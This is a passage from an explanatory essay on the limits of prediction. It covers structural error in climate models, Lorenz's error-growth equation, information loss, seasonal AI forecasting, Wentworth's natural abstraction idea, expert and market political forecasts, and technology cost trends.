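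In the pond example, the imperfect model still gave roughly the right long-run averages. By week 16 the apprentices' distributions had begun to look alike again, and by week 32 both resembled the long-run distribution of the logistic map. Frigg and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that similar rules need not have similar long-run distributions, and that the climate has no fixed long-run distribution while conditions keep changing.

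The logistic map shows that a small error in a model can greatly change its long-run behaviour. With a multiplier of 4, the population varies chaotically over the whole range from 0 to 1. Changing the multiplier to 3.96027 alters the one-week predictions by less than 0.01, but the population then eventually settles into a four-week cycle of about 0.50, 0.99, 0.04 and 0.15 from almost any starting value.

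Frigg and colleagues' practical criticism is limited to UKCP09, a set of British climate projections that offered daily weather series on a 5 km grid and probabilities for the hottest day in central London in 2080. They stress that their criticism casts no doubt on the reality or risks of human-caused climate change, for which the evidence comes from basic physics and observations.

Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject criticisms by Eric Winsberg and his co-authors. They restate their claim as a conditional: if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits, in principle, how well the model can produce probabilities fit for decisions. This leaves open which models are unstable and whether the instability affects the quantities people want to predict. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, notes that where such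 limits exist, adding processes or computing power would not easily remove them. Lam also says writers sometimes use "hawkmoth effect" a bit loosely.

The pond example proves mathematically that a small error in the equations can ruin a forecast's probabilities, and Smale's theorem rules out a general guarantee of stability. Neither establishes that a particular climate projection is misleading, which depends on the size of the model's errors, the lead time and the quantity predicted. Nabergall and colleagues want modellers to judge each case separately, which seems the better policy. They accept that in some cases model error seems to destroy a forecast's skill faster than chaos does.

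### Several models and wider intervals

Forecasters can combine several models, hoping that their errors partly cancel. Frigg and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, because nobody can define the set of all possible models, there is no obvious way to spread probability over it, and existing models may not include a true one. Bschir and Braunack-Mayer (2018), in *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty*, think this underrates statisticians' tools for handling model uncertainty, though they accept that serious limits remain for climate models.

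An average can be more accurate than its members even if none of them is true, but only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose *n* models each have a typical error of σ, with no tendency to be too high or too low overall, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. The typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*)

If ten models have unrelated errors, their average has about 32% of the error of a single model. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average has about 74%, and adding more models can't bring it below about 71%. Climate models share many methods and have similar gaps, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent models would be.

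Forecasters can also express less confidence than the ensemble implies. For a quantity such as temperature, this means giving a wider interval. For odds, Frigg and colleagues try setting a minimum probability, or floor. If the floor is, say, 5%, the casino treats every event as at least 5% likely and so never returns more than £20 on a £1 bet. Seven gamblers won without a floor, two with a floor of 5%, one with 10% and none with 20%.

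This protection gives gamblers poor odds. With a floor of 20%, someone who put £1 on each of the 32 bins would get back at most £5. Even with a floor of 5%, they would get back at most £20 of their £32, far worse than roulette, yet two gamblers still beat the casino. The numbers are also no longer probabilities, because with a 20% floor an event rated at 95% has an opposite rated at 20%, and the two add up to 115%. Frigg and colleagues leave open how to make decisions with such numbers.

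### Checking against past forecasts

The Freshman had no good way of choosing the floor in advance, but a record of past forecasts could have helped. The overconfident weather forecaster could use such a record to replace every 10% with 30% and every 90% with 70%, matching how often it rained. This would improve the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.223 and raise skill from zero to about 0.11, without any change to the weather model. The correction works only if the model keeps making the same kind of mistake.

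Checking forecast probabilities also takes many outcomes. If an event has a 10% chance of happening, its frequency in 100 trials typically differs from 10% by three percentage points, so a hundred forecasts are usually enough to distinguish a 10% chance from a 20% chance. Daily forecasts of the next day's rain produce 100 outcomes in just over three months, but yearly forecasts take a century, or longer if the outcomes arrive decades later.

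The past forecasts must also have the same lead time as the forecast being judged. A record of two-week forecasts would have made the Freshman's model look sound, although its eight-week forecasts were useless. The Freshman could have found the fault in the four-week odds by recording four-week forecasts and their outcomes for a few years before opening the casino.

Nobody can check a forecast for London's hottest day in 2080 against the outcome before 2080. Modellers can test whether their models reproduce past climates, but they may have adjusted the models to fit those same records, and the future may differ from anything in them. Thompson and Smith's *Escape from model land* argues that decisions hold up better when based on a best estimate of real-world quantities than on the "optimal" output of an imperfect simulation. For climate, it recommends stating subjective judgements about how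 the model relates to the real system. A climate scientist might say, for example, that there is a one-in-five chance that the real temperature will fall outside the range of all the models. Other scientists can then question that figure decades before the outcome is known.

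## How forecasts level off, and what stays predictable

The error in a weather forecast stops growing when the forecast is no closer to the real weather than a weather map from the same date in another year. Lorenz (1975) called this guesswork, by which he meant picking a realistic state of the atmosphere at random. A short equation describes how the error grows to this limit.

### The error-growth equation

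Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, assumed that errors grow according to

d*E*/d*t* = *aE*(1 − *E*/*E*ₘₐₓ)

Here *E* is the typical error, *E*ₘₐₓ is the value at which it levels off, and *a* is the growth rate of tiny errors. The error grows exponentially while it is small, and then the term in brackets reduces its growth to zero as *E* approaches *E*ₘₐₓ.

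Suppose tiny errors double every two days and a forecast starts with an error of 1% of the maximum. Under this equation, the ratio of the error to the gap between the error and its maximum, *E* ÷ (*E*ₘₐₓ − *E*), doubles every two days throughout. The ratio starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 1 to 1 when the error is half the maximum, which takes 6.6 doublings, or 13.3 days. Halving the initial error lowers the starting ratio to 1 to 199 and adds two days, so the error reaches half the maximum after 15.3 days.

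| Day | Exponential growth from 1% | Error-growth equation from 1% | Error-growth equation from 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| 8 | 16% | 14% | 7% |
| 12 | 64% | 39% | 24% |
| 16 | 256% | 72% | 56% |
| 20 | 1,024% | 91% | 84% |
| 24 | 4,096% | 98% | 95% |

Lorenz tested the equation on forecasts that the European Centre (ECMWF) had made during 100 days of the winter of 1980–81. Each day's analysis and the previous day's forecast for that day were two slightly different versions of the same weather, and ECMWF had already run its model forward from both. Lorenz therefore had a large twin experiment without running the model again. The smallest differences between paired forecasts, about 25 metres in the 500-hectopascal height, took 3.5 days to double. Larger differences grew more slowly and levelled off at about 110 metres.

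The best fit gave a doubling time of 2.4 days for tiny errors. This is consistent with the 3.5 days that Lorenz measured, because growth slows as errors approach their maximum, and 25 metres is almost a quarter of that maximum. The equation gives 3.6 days for growth from 25 to 50 metres. Lorenz got a doubling time of 1.85 days after correcting the model's average errors and looking only at the Northern Hemisphere. He concluded that ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time, even without a better one-day forecast, and that halving the one-day error would add about two more days.

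Lorenz's 1982 equation lacks the term *β* that later researchers added for thunderstorms and other small features. Lorenz knew that such features limit the accuracy of a one-day forecast, so he applied the equation only from the first day onwards. He conceded that other curves would fit his data about as well. Bednář and Kantz (2022), in *Prediction error growth in a more realistic atmospheric toy model*, simulated an atmosphere with three scales of motion and found that errors did not grow exponentially and that a power law described the first days better. The 1982 equation still usefully summarises how error growth slows, and Magnusson (2026), in *Perspective Paper on Lorenz (1982)*, applies it to recent ECMWF forecasts and uses it to discuss machine-learning ones.

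### Why a single forecast ends up worse than the average

At long lead times, the typical error of a single forecast is √2 times that of the seasonal average. If a town's temperature typically departs from the seasonal average by 3°C, using that average as the forecast gives a typical error of 3°C. A realistic model also produces departures of about 3°C, but at long lead times these are unrelated to the real ones. The average squares of unrelated departures add, so the average squared error is 9 + 9 = 18 and the typical error is about 4.2°C.

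More generally, let σ be the typical departure from normal and *r* the correlation between predicted and real departures. If the forecasts have the right average and the right amount of variation,

typical error of a single forecast = σ√(2(1 − *r*))

A forecaster can reduce the error by multiplying each predicted departure from normal by *r*, which pulls the forecast towards normal. The typical error is then σ√(1 − *r*²), which is never larger than σ.

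| Correlation *r* | Error of a single forecast, as a multiple of σ | Error after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

A single forecast therefore stops being more accurate than the seasonal average when the correlation falls to 0.5, a little below the 0.6 that forecasters usually treat as the lowest useful value. Its error is then 71% of the maximum. In the example where the error started at 1%, it reaches this level on day 16. The forecast still contains information at that point, which shrinking it toward the seasonal average could recover.

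Lorenz thought this was a fault in the way forecasters measured error. He noted that at six days, a map of average conditions for the season, with slight random variation added, would have had a lower error than ECMWF's model, yet no serious modeller would have accepted it as a replacement. Unlike a single forecast, the map would not have looked like real weather, because it would have shown no storms of realistic strength.

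As the runs in an ensemble drift apart, their departures from normal cancel, so their average moves towards normal without any adjustment and its typical error settles near σ. If the ensemble is reliable, its full set of probabilities also settles on the baseline. Buizza and Leutbecher point out that an ensemble with too much or too little spread can end up worse than climatology.

They also tested single forecasts against a randomly chosen stretch of past weather, so that the √2 penalty applied to both. For the 500-hectopascal height in the Northern Hemisphere, the single forecast kept significant skill for 17 days, and the ensemble beat the full range of past weather for 22 days. In the Southern Hemisphere, the single forecast lasted longer, at 21.5 days compared with 19 for the ensemble. The two tests use different scores, so this reversal doesn't mean that a single forecast is more informative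 there.

### How information is lost

Error depends on how a forecaster uses the observations, whereas information theory measures how much any forecaster could get out of them. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of it. The information that present observations contain about a future event is

information = uncertainty without the observations − uncertainty with them

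Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, explains that if forecasts are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, this quantity equals the largest possible improvement over the baseline. For the calibrated forecaster in the place where it rains every other day, a forecast of 10% or 90% leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it supplies 0.53 bits. A forecast of 50% supplies none. The three kinds of forecast supply an average of 0.35 bits out of a possible one.

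If a system's whole state evolves by a fixed rule, whether random or deterministic, the information that today's observations give about its future state can never increase with lead time. The state on day ten depends only on the state on day nine and perhaps some new randomness that is independent of today's observations. Anything these observations reveal about day ten must therefore be included in what they reveal about day nine. In the doubling map, knowing 30 binary digits of the state gives 30 bits of information, and each step removes one bit.

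*Predictability in a changing climate* (DelSole and Tippett, 2017) defines a variable as unpredictable when observations do not change its forecast probabilities. By this definition, a coin toss is unpredictable even though "50% heads" is a good forecast.

The rule applies to the whole state, but part of the state can become more predictable at a longer lead time. Catt gives the example of a quantity that depends on its value twelve steps earlier, much as this December's sales may resemble last December's. The present value provides about 0.2 bits of information about the next value, almost none about the sixth, and 0.7 bits about the twelfth. The system stores the past twelve values and more, so it retains this information throughout, but the value at step six contains almost none of it.

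Information can also survive in details too fine for anyone to use. Kleeman's *Information Theory and Dynamical System Predictability* shows that when a deterministic system changes continuously, the difference between the forecast probabilities and the baseline never shrinks if we count every detail of the state. Over time, the difference moves into ever finer details. If we group nearby states together, as any real measurement does, the difference usually declines and the forecast approaches the baseline.

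### Averages over large areas and long periods

Averaging helps because unpredictable details partly cancel. In a simple example, each day's temperature is the sum of a slow part, which typically departs from normal by 1°C, and fast weather, which typically adds or subtracts 3°C. The forecaster knows the slow part exactly but nothing about the fast part. For a single day, the error is 3°C compared with 3.16°C for the baseline, so skill is only 0.05. If the fast part is unrelated from day to day, it contributes only 3/√7, or 1.1°C, to a weekly average, and skill rises to 0.25. For a four-week average, skill is 0.51. Real weather persists for several days, so averaging cancels it more slowly.

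Real forecasts show this effect in their forecast skill horizon, the lead time at which an ensemble stops being significantly better than climatology. Buizza and colleagues give the following horizons for temperature about 1.5 km above sea level. The first column of figures is for the temperature at a single moment, including features as small as 170 km.

| Region | Moment, 170 km | Moment, 3,000 km | Two-day average, 170 km | Eight-day average, 170 km |
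|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Hemisphere | 23 days | over 32 | 25 | over 28 |
| Southern Hemisphere | 16.5 days | 23 | 18 | 25 |
| Tropics | 22 days | 26.5 | 26 | over 28 |

For entries with "over", the forecast horizon reached the end of the forecasts that could be checked. Larger areas and longer averaging periods generally add 5 to 12 days to the horizon. The horizon in the north is also longer in winter than in summer, probably because large, slow patterns dominate winter weather, while summer has more small storms.

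Forecasts of some large patterns have improved quickly. The Madden–Julian Oscillation is a broad region of cloud and rain that travels eastward around the tropics over several weeks. In 2013 ECMWF could predict it about 27 days ahead, nine days further than in 2004.

Even for forecasts of a single moment, the horizons in the table are longer than the roughly two weeks usually given as the limit for day-to-day weather. Buizza and colleagues credit better models, more accurate starting states and the use of ensembles. The test also counts any statistically significant advantage over climatology, however small.

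### Slow variables

Long-range weather forecasts depend heavily on parts of the climate system that change slowly, such as sea surface temperature, soil moisture, snow cover and sea ice thickness. These remain predictable after the details of the atmosphere no longer are, and they influence the air above them. El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that affects weather around the world, is the best-established example. DelSole and Tippett cite an estimate that errors in predicting it take several months to double, compared with about two days for errors in predicting the atmosphere.

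DelSole and Tippett point out that slow variables make it harder to choose a baseline. Some droughts, for example, last more than a decade. If the baseline covers many centuries, with and without such droughts, then simply forecasting that the present drought will continue will beat that baseline for years, and a forecaster could claim to predict the weather years ahead. They suggest using a baseline that already takes the slow conditions into account, so that only the additional information counts as skill.

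### Training a model to ignore the details

A forecaster can also design a model around what remains predictable. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) does this for forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Most AI weather models are trained to reproduce every value on a future weather map, including many that nobody could predict. S2S-JEPA instead compresses a week of weather into a set of numbers called a latent state and learns to predict the latent state of the following week. Repeating this step six times gives a six-week forecast. Separate networks then convert the latent states into temperature, pressure and rainfall, and their errors aren't used to train the main model.

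The researchers didn't specify which features are slow. They expected the model to keep the slow features because unpredictable details are useless for predicting the next latent state. If the model gave every week the same latent state, its predictions would always be right but contain no information, like the description of rule 110 in which every block is white. To prevent this, Dong and Mengaldo took the targets from a slowly updated copy of the compression network.

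The test of S2S-JEPA used 102 start dates between December 2023 and November 2025 and compared its forecasts with the average of ECMWF's 101-member ensemble. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal for weekly averages of temperature and pressure and weekly totals of rain and snow. Each cell lists ECMWF's correlation first, then S2S-JEPA's.

| Quantity | Week 3 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
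|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature over land | 0.35, 0.29 | 0.20, 0.24 | 0.18, 0.23 |
| Sea-level pressure | 0.47, 0.34 | 0.29, 0.28 | 0.26, 0.28 |
| Rain and snow over land | 0.27, 0.19 | 0.17, 0.16 | 0.16, 0.15 |

At week 3, S2S-JEPA was significantly worse for all three. At weeks 5 and 6 it was significantly better for temperature, and the other differences were not significant. Its probability forecasts were also significantly better for rain and snow in both weeks, and for temperature in week 6.

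These forecasts are still weak. By the shrinking formula, a correlation of 0.23 reduces the typical error by less than 3% compared with the seasonal average, and ECMWF's 0.18 reduces it by less than 2%. Some of the temperature correlation may also come from the long-term warming trend. When Dong and Mengaldo removed that trend to score the probability forecasts, skill at week 6 was 0.043 for S2S-JEPA and 0.031 for ECMWF, where 1 would be perfect.

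The best evidence for Dong and Mengaldo's idea comes from a second model with the same main network and data, which they trained to predict the weather maps directly. Averaged over the three quantities, its correlation in week 1 was 0.62, slightly higher than S2S-JEPA's 0.61. By week 6 it had fallen to 0.12, against 0.22 for S2S-JEPA. However, the second model had the harder task of predicting seven daily maps for each week instead of weekly averages, and Dong and Mengaldo note that other models have made good forecasts at this range by predicting maps. They have not yet examined what the latent states contain, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that S2S-JEPA works by tracking slow variables.

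Versions that predicted the target week directly did worse from week 2 onwards than stepping forward one week at a time. The researchers had expected the opposite, because repeated steps accumulate errors. In week 6, the direct version with a separate network for each week reached a correlation of 0.19, and the one with a single network for all six weeks reached 0.14.

### Responses to known outside forces

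Nobody can predict the temperature in London on a particular day next July, but that day will probably be warmer than most days in January. This forecast relies on the Earth's tilt, which changes how much sunlight London receives over the year, and doesn't use today's weather.

DelSole and Tippett separate two kinds of predictability. Initial-value predictability comes from knowing the present state and fades with lead time. They measure it by how much information observations add to the baseline. Forced predictability comes from known changes in outside influences, which shift the baseline, and they measure it by how far the baseline has moved since a chosen date. The two measures add up to total predictability. Without the measure of forced predictability, a correct forecast of global warming would count as having no skill, because an up-to-date baseline would already include the warming.

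If we know that a die is weighted towards sixes, we can predict that sixes will come up more often, but we still can't predict the next throw. A climate projection similarly estimates how the statistics of weather will change as greenhouse gases build up. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) stress in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that such a projection is not a weather forecast for a particular day decades ahead.

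Chaos in the atmosphere therefore doesn't rule out useful climate projections, but these projections have other weaknesses. Each one depends on an assumed path for greenhouse gases and other influences, and the equations of the atmosphere can't be used to forecast future emissions. The model must also respond correctly to conditions that have no precedent in the observations. Beucler and colleagues doubt that an AI model could learn these responses from observations alone. They argue that such models need greenhouse gases, aerosols and other influences as separate inputs that researchers can change one at a time, and that developers should test the models under conditions outside their training data.

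### Conserved quantities and Wentworth's argument

In an isolated system, some quantities, such as total energy, never change. If billiard balls rolled without friction and lost no energy when they collided, chaos would amplify small errors in their measured positions until, after a few dozen collisions, a forecaster had no idea where any ball was. But a measurement of their total energy that was accurate to within 1% at the start would still be accurate to within 1% after a million collisions.

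The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has built a theory of concepts on this contrast. He argues that chaos erases nearly everything a forecaster knows about the balls except the total energy, the number of balls and the size of the table. Similarly, for a gas in a sealed, insulated box, the quantities that survive are the energy, the number of molecules and the volume, which together determine the temperature and pressure. Physicists use these variables to describe a gas, and in Wentworth's view the variables are good abstractions because they contain all the present information that still matters later.

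Wentworth's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives a broader version, in which an abstraction summarises the information about one part of the world that is relevant "far away" in space or time. When two people talk, the chaotic motion of the air between them hides the movements of individual molecules in the speaker's throat, but the sound still reaches the listener. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many different kinds of mind would arrive at roughly the same ones.

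The argument depends on three assumptions. The forecaster must start with some uncertainty, because if the measurement were perfect there would be no error for chaos to amplify. Chaos must also thoroughly mix everything except the quantities that last. It does so quickly in a gas but not in the solar system, where the shapes of the giant planets' orbits remain predictable for far longer than the planets' positions along them. Finally, the quantities that last must be few, because a summary of a gas with 10²⁵ molecules would be useless if it needed almost 10²⁵ numbers. Wentworth presents the existence of short summaries as an observation about the world and doesn't claim to derive it from chaos.

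Real systems also exchange energy with their surroundings. Friction slows billiard balls, and a room gains and loses heat, so its temperature is a useful summary for an hour but perhaps not for a week. The quantities that make good abstractions therefore depend on the lead time. Other information lasts because something copies or protects it, as cells do with genes. Such information fits Wentworth's broad definition, but chaos and conservation laws don't explain why it lasts.

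The mathematics behind the hypothesis has had a mixed reception. In *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, writes that Wentworth has fine intuitions but that the technical ideas did not impress him. A reply to the review concedes that extending the results to finite approximations was harder than expected. This gap is serious because real summaries, such as the temperature of a room, are almost always approximate.

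The billiards argument is persuasive about energy and temperature, but it supports the claim about most human concepts much more weakly. The quantities that stay predictable may also not be the ones a forecaster needs. For example, knowing the total energy of the balls doesn't help a player predict which one will drop into a pocket next.

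## How accuracy falls with time in politics and technology

Researchers collect forecasts about politics and technology and score them once the outcomes are known. They can't use twin experiments to see how fast errors grow, as weather researchers can, because nobody has equations for politics or technology that a computer could step forward in time. Accuracy falls with lead time in both fields, but much faster on some questions than on others.

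### Experts up to five years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts in the late twentieth century. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) analysed 82,361 predictions by 284 people in fields such as political science, economics and journalism, according to a review on Iowa City Public Library's page for its sequel, *Superforecasting*. Most of the predictions looked one, three or five years ahead. Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, or base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

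Critics often took Tetlock's earlier study of expert political forecasts to mean that experts do no better than chimps throwing darts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, reply that the study never showed this and had no data on whether forecasting is futile beyond five years. Accuracy fell with lead time, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the kind of event. Tetlock had earlier written that expert accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. These accounts are compatible, because forecasts can be close to chance on average while some questions remain predictable for longer.

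### Superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, ran four yearly forecasting tournaments between university teams. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year. Its thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012 (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*). Most of the events were between a few months and a year away.

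Each year the project picked the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them in teams. About 70% of them kept that status the following year, whereas their scores would have fallen back if they had mostly been lucky. Over the four years, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than other forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Tetlock later reported that, by another measure, superforecasters did about as well at 400 days as ordinary people did at about 80.

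The horizon on these questions therefore depended heavily on the forecaster, so most people's forecasts fell well short of any intrinsic limit. The comparison is not enough to determine how errors grow, because it measures only one point, where a gain of 200 days and a threefold gain are the same.

Several things besides talent improved the forecasts. An hour of training taught volunteers to start from similar past cases, among other habits, and teams did better than people working alone. How often forecasters updated their probabilities predicted their accuracy better than any other behaviour. The project also combined its volunteers' forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to people with good records. It then usually moved the result closer to 0 or 100%, because if several people each arrive at 70% from different evidence, their combined evidence may justify more than 70%. The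 combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. But one expert told AI Impacts that later data made the success of moving forecasts closer to 0 or 100% look like a fluke.

These results cover questions with lead times of up to about a year. AI Impacts warns that the comparison between 300 and 100 days might not hold for other kinds of questions, since weather information goes out of date in days while climate information lasts for decades.

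### Prediction markets

On the trading platforms Kalshi and Polymarket, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Many readers therefore treat a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, tested this reading on 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts, up to the end of 2025. Le fitted the equation

log odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log odds implied by the price

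where the odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, prices are calibrated. If *a* is 0 and *b* is above 1, they are too close to 50%, and if *b* is below 1 they are too extreme. The table gives *b* for Kalshi, by the time left until the contract closed.

| Subject | Under 1 hour | 1–2 days | 2–7 days | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
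| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

More than a month before contracts closed, prices were too close to 50 cents in every subject except entertainment. Political prices had this bias at almost every lead time. With *b* at 1.83 and *a* at 0, a political contract that costs 70 cents a week before it closes has about an 83% chance of paying out. Le estimates that about half of the variation in *b* is statistical noise, but political prices on Polymarket had the same bias.

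These figures measure calibration, not skill. When *b* is above 1, a reader could make better forecasts by moving every price further from 50%, so the prices contain more information than they seem to. A rise in *b* with lead time therefore doesn't measure how quickly that information runs out.

Some long-range prices are also low for a reason unrelated to forecasting. For months, a Polymarket contract that would pay $1 if Jesus Christ did not return in 2025 sold for about 96 cents. Read as a probability, that price implies a 4% chance of his return. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, argue that such prices are low because buyers can't use their money until the contract pays out. If traders want a return of 5% a year, a certain dollar is worth about 95 cents a year before it is paid and 99.9 cents a week before.

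Near-certain contracts on Polymarket tend to be cheaper the longer they have left to run. Adjusting for the cost of locking up money until a contract settles removed 48 to 88% of this pattern. The true share may be lower, because Gebele and Matthes left out markets whose prices later reversed sharply, including some where traders were right to doubt the outcome. Locked-up money also can't explain the gap between 70 and 83 cents in politics, since a week's delay costs a trader only a fraction of a cent.

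### Why raw comparisons mislead

A forecaster's score can get worse with lead time even if their knowledge doesn't. Suppose a border has a 5% chance of changing in each five-year period. Its chance of changing at least once in 25 years is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Someone who knows these probabilities exactly will have an average Brier score of 0.048 on the five-year question and 0.175 on the 25-year one. The second score is almost four times worse only because the outcome is less certain. Comparing each score with the baseline for the same lead time removes this effect.

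People also ask different questions about the distant future than about the near future. A prediction market's contracts that settle tomorrow include football matches and the price of bitcoin, while those that settle next year include elections and wars. If forecasts for next year are less accurate, the reason may be the subject rather than the longer horizon. It is fairer to track accuracy on the same set of questions as their dates approach.

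Unresolved questions cause a further bias. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of 100 events happening by 2050, and all the probabilities are correct. By 2030, perhaps five of the events have happened. Only those five questions have an answer, because nobody can mark the others "no" until 2050. In 2030, the forecaster therefore seems to have given 20% to things that always happen. Le's Polymarket data contain only resolved contracts, so they could have a mild version of this bias. The Kalshi data begin in July 2021 and can't include lead times longer than four and a half years.

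Older forecasts cover longer periods, but Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that many are too vague to score. Sometimes the measurements needed to check them no longer exist. One of the clearer forecasts it discusses, made in 1980, was that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual population in 2000 was about 6.1 billion.

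Political forecasts can also change what they predict, as the traffic forecast for the bridge did. If analysts warn that a country will probably have nuclear weapons in 25 years, other governments have 25 years to respond with sanctions, inspections or promises of protection. If these work, the warning counts as a mistake, although it may have been right about what would have happened otherwise. A forecast that a bank will fail can instead help cause the failure, because customers who believe it withdraw their money. Longer-range forecasts give people more time to react. A forecaster can give separate probabilities for what will happen if governments act and if they don't, but only the forecast for what they actually do can be checked.

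### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

The best evidence on longer lead times comes from a small part of Tetlock's early research. Tetlock and colleagues asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for probabilities over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Scoring could not be finished until 2022, when the last 25-year forecasts came due. The forecasters were anonymous and spent about a minute on each country, so their answers are unlikely to have influenced events.

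The questions covered things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare that it had nuclear weapons and the probability that it would test one. The 1997 group also considered 40 possible border changes and secessions. The table shows the average Brier scores, where lower is better. The baseline gives every event in a group the same probability, equal to the share of those events that eventually happened, which no one could have known at the time.

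| Subject | Years ahead | Baseline | Experts on the subject | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The experts' skill on nuclear weapons was about 0.7 at ten years and 0.5 at 25, compared with 0.3 and 0.2 for the others. Skill couldn't be measured at five years because there had been only one new nuclear power among 42 cases. On borders, the experts did no better than the others. Both groups had a skill of 0.3 to 0.4 at five and ten years, but only about 0.1 at 25.

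The nuclear experts were better at distinguishing countries that would test a weapon from those that would not. Over 25 years, they had given an average probability of 72% to countries that later tested one and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% from the other forecasters. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a companion article, reports how often a forecaster would rank a country that changed above one that didn't, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. On the 25-year nuclear questions, experts scored 0.97 and other forecasters 0.89. The article suggests that most of the questions may have been fairly easy.

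One forecaster wrote in 1997 that many states could build a nuclear bomb but that powerful forces deterred them, with South Asia and North Korea the worrying exceptions. Specialists probably had an advantage in predicting which states would build one, because a weapons programme takes years and leaves signs they can recognise. Border changes often follow wars and the collapse of governments, which give less warning.

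The nuclear result is less impressive than "25 years" suggests. It depends on India, Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan and North Korea appeared in both years' questions, so there were five successes to predict. Four came within ten years of the forecast, and the fifth, North Korea's 2006 test, came 18 years after the 1988 forecast. The forecasters do deserve credit for judging that countries such as Libya and Japan would probably not test a weapon during the 25 years. Four of the nine border changes came after the first ten years, which may be one reason why skill fell so far on that question.

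In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The nuclear experts put it at 11% and the other forecasters at 18%. No one used one, so the experts scored better, but a single nuclear attack would have reversed the ranking. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without an attack, so we can't tell from this one outcome which group's estimate was closer to the true risk.

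### Whether long-range political forecasting is impossible

The nuclear experts easily beat a baseline that used hindsight, and even the border forecasts beat it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that long-range political forecasting is impossible because large-scale history is too complex, but these results show that this isn't true of every political question.

Their claim is much more plausible for questions that depend on particular people and events. Tetlock and colleagues themselves call it far-fetched to think anyone could name the US president 25 years ahead, so they chose questions they thought could be answered. They also acknowledge that the period was fairly calm. The evidence for skill at this range comes from a few dozen people.

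An event can be predictable even if experts forecast it badly. Sotala explains in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that people become experts only if they get good feedback on their judgements. He cites James Shanteau's comparison of professions, in which weather forecasters perform well and intelligence analysts badly. Someone who makes 25-year political forecasts may learn the result only once in a career, and would probably forecast badly even where reliable signs exist. The failures in Tetlock's studies are therefore better evidence of practical limits than of intrinsic ones.

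### The cost of technologies

Records of what technologies cost provide far more cases. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 products, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 that were clearly getting cheaper. They treated each cost as a random walk with drift, which means a steady trend plus a random shock each year:

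log cost next year = log cost this year + trend + shock

The forecaster works with the logarithms of costs because costs tend to fall by a percentage each year. The forecaster takes the average of the last *m* yearly changes as the trend and assumes that it will continue.

Such a forecast has two sources of error. Future shocks accumulate as in any random walk, so their variance (the average squared error) grows in proportion to the lead time τ. The estimated trend is also slightly wrong, and like the navigator's error about the ship's speed, this mistake adds the same amount every year. Its variance grows with τ², but is smaller if the record is longer. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock,

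variance of the forecast error = *K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The table uses six yearly changes and measures the typical error in units of *K*.

| Years ahead (τ) | Variance from shocks (τ) | Variance from the trend (τ²/6) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
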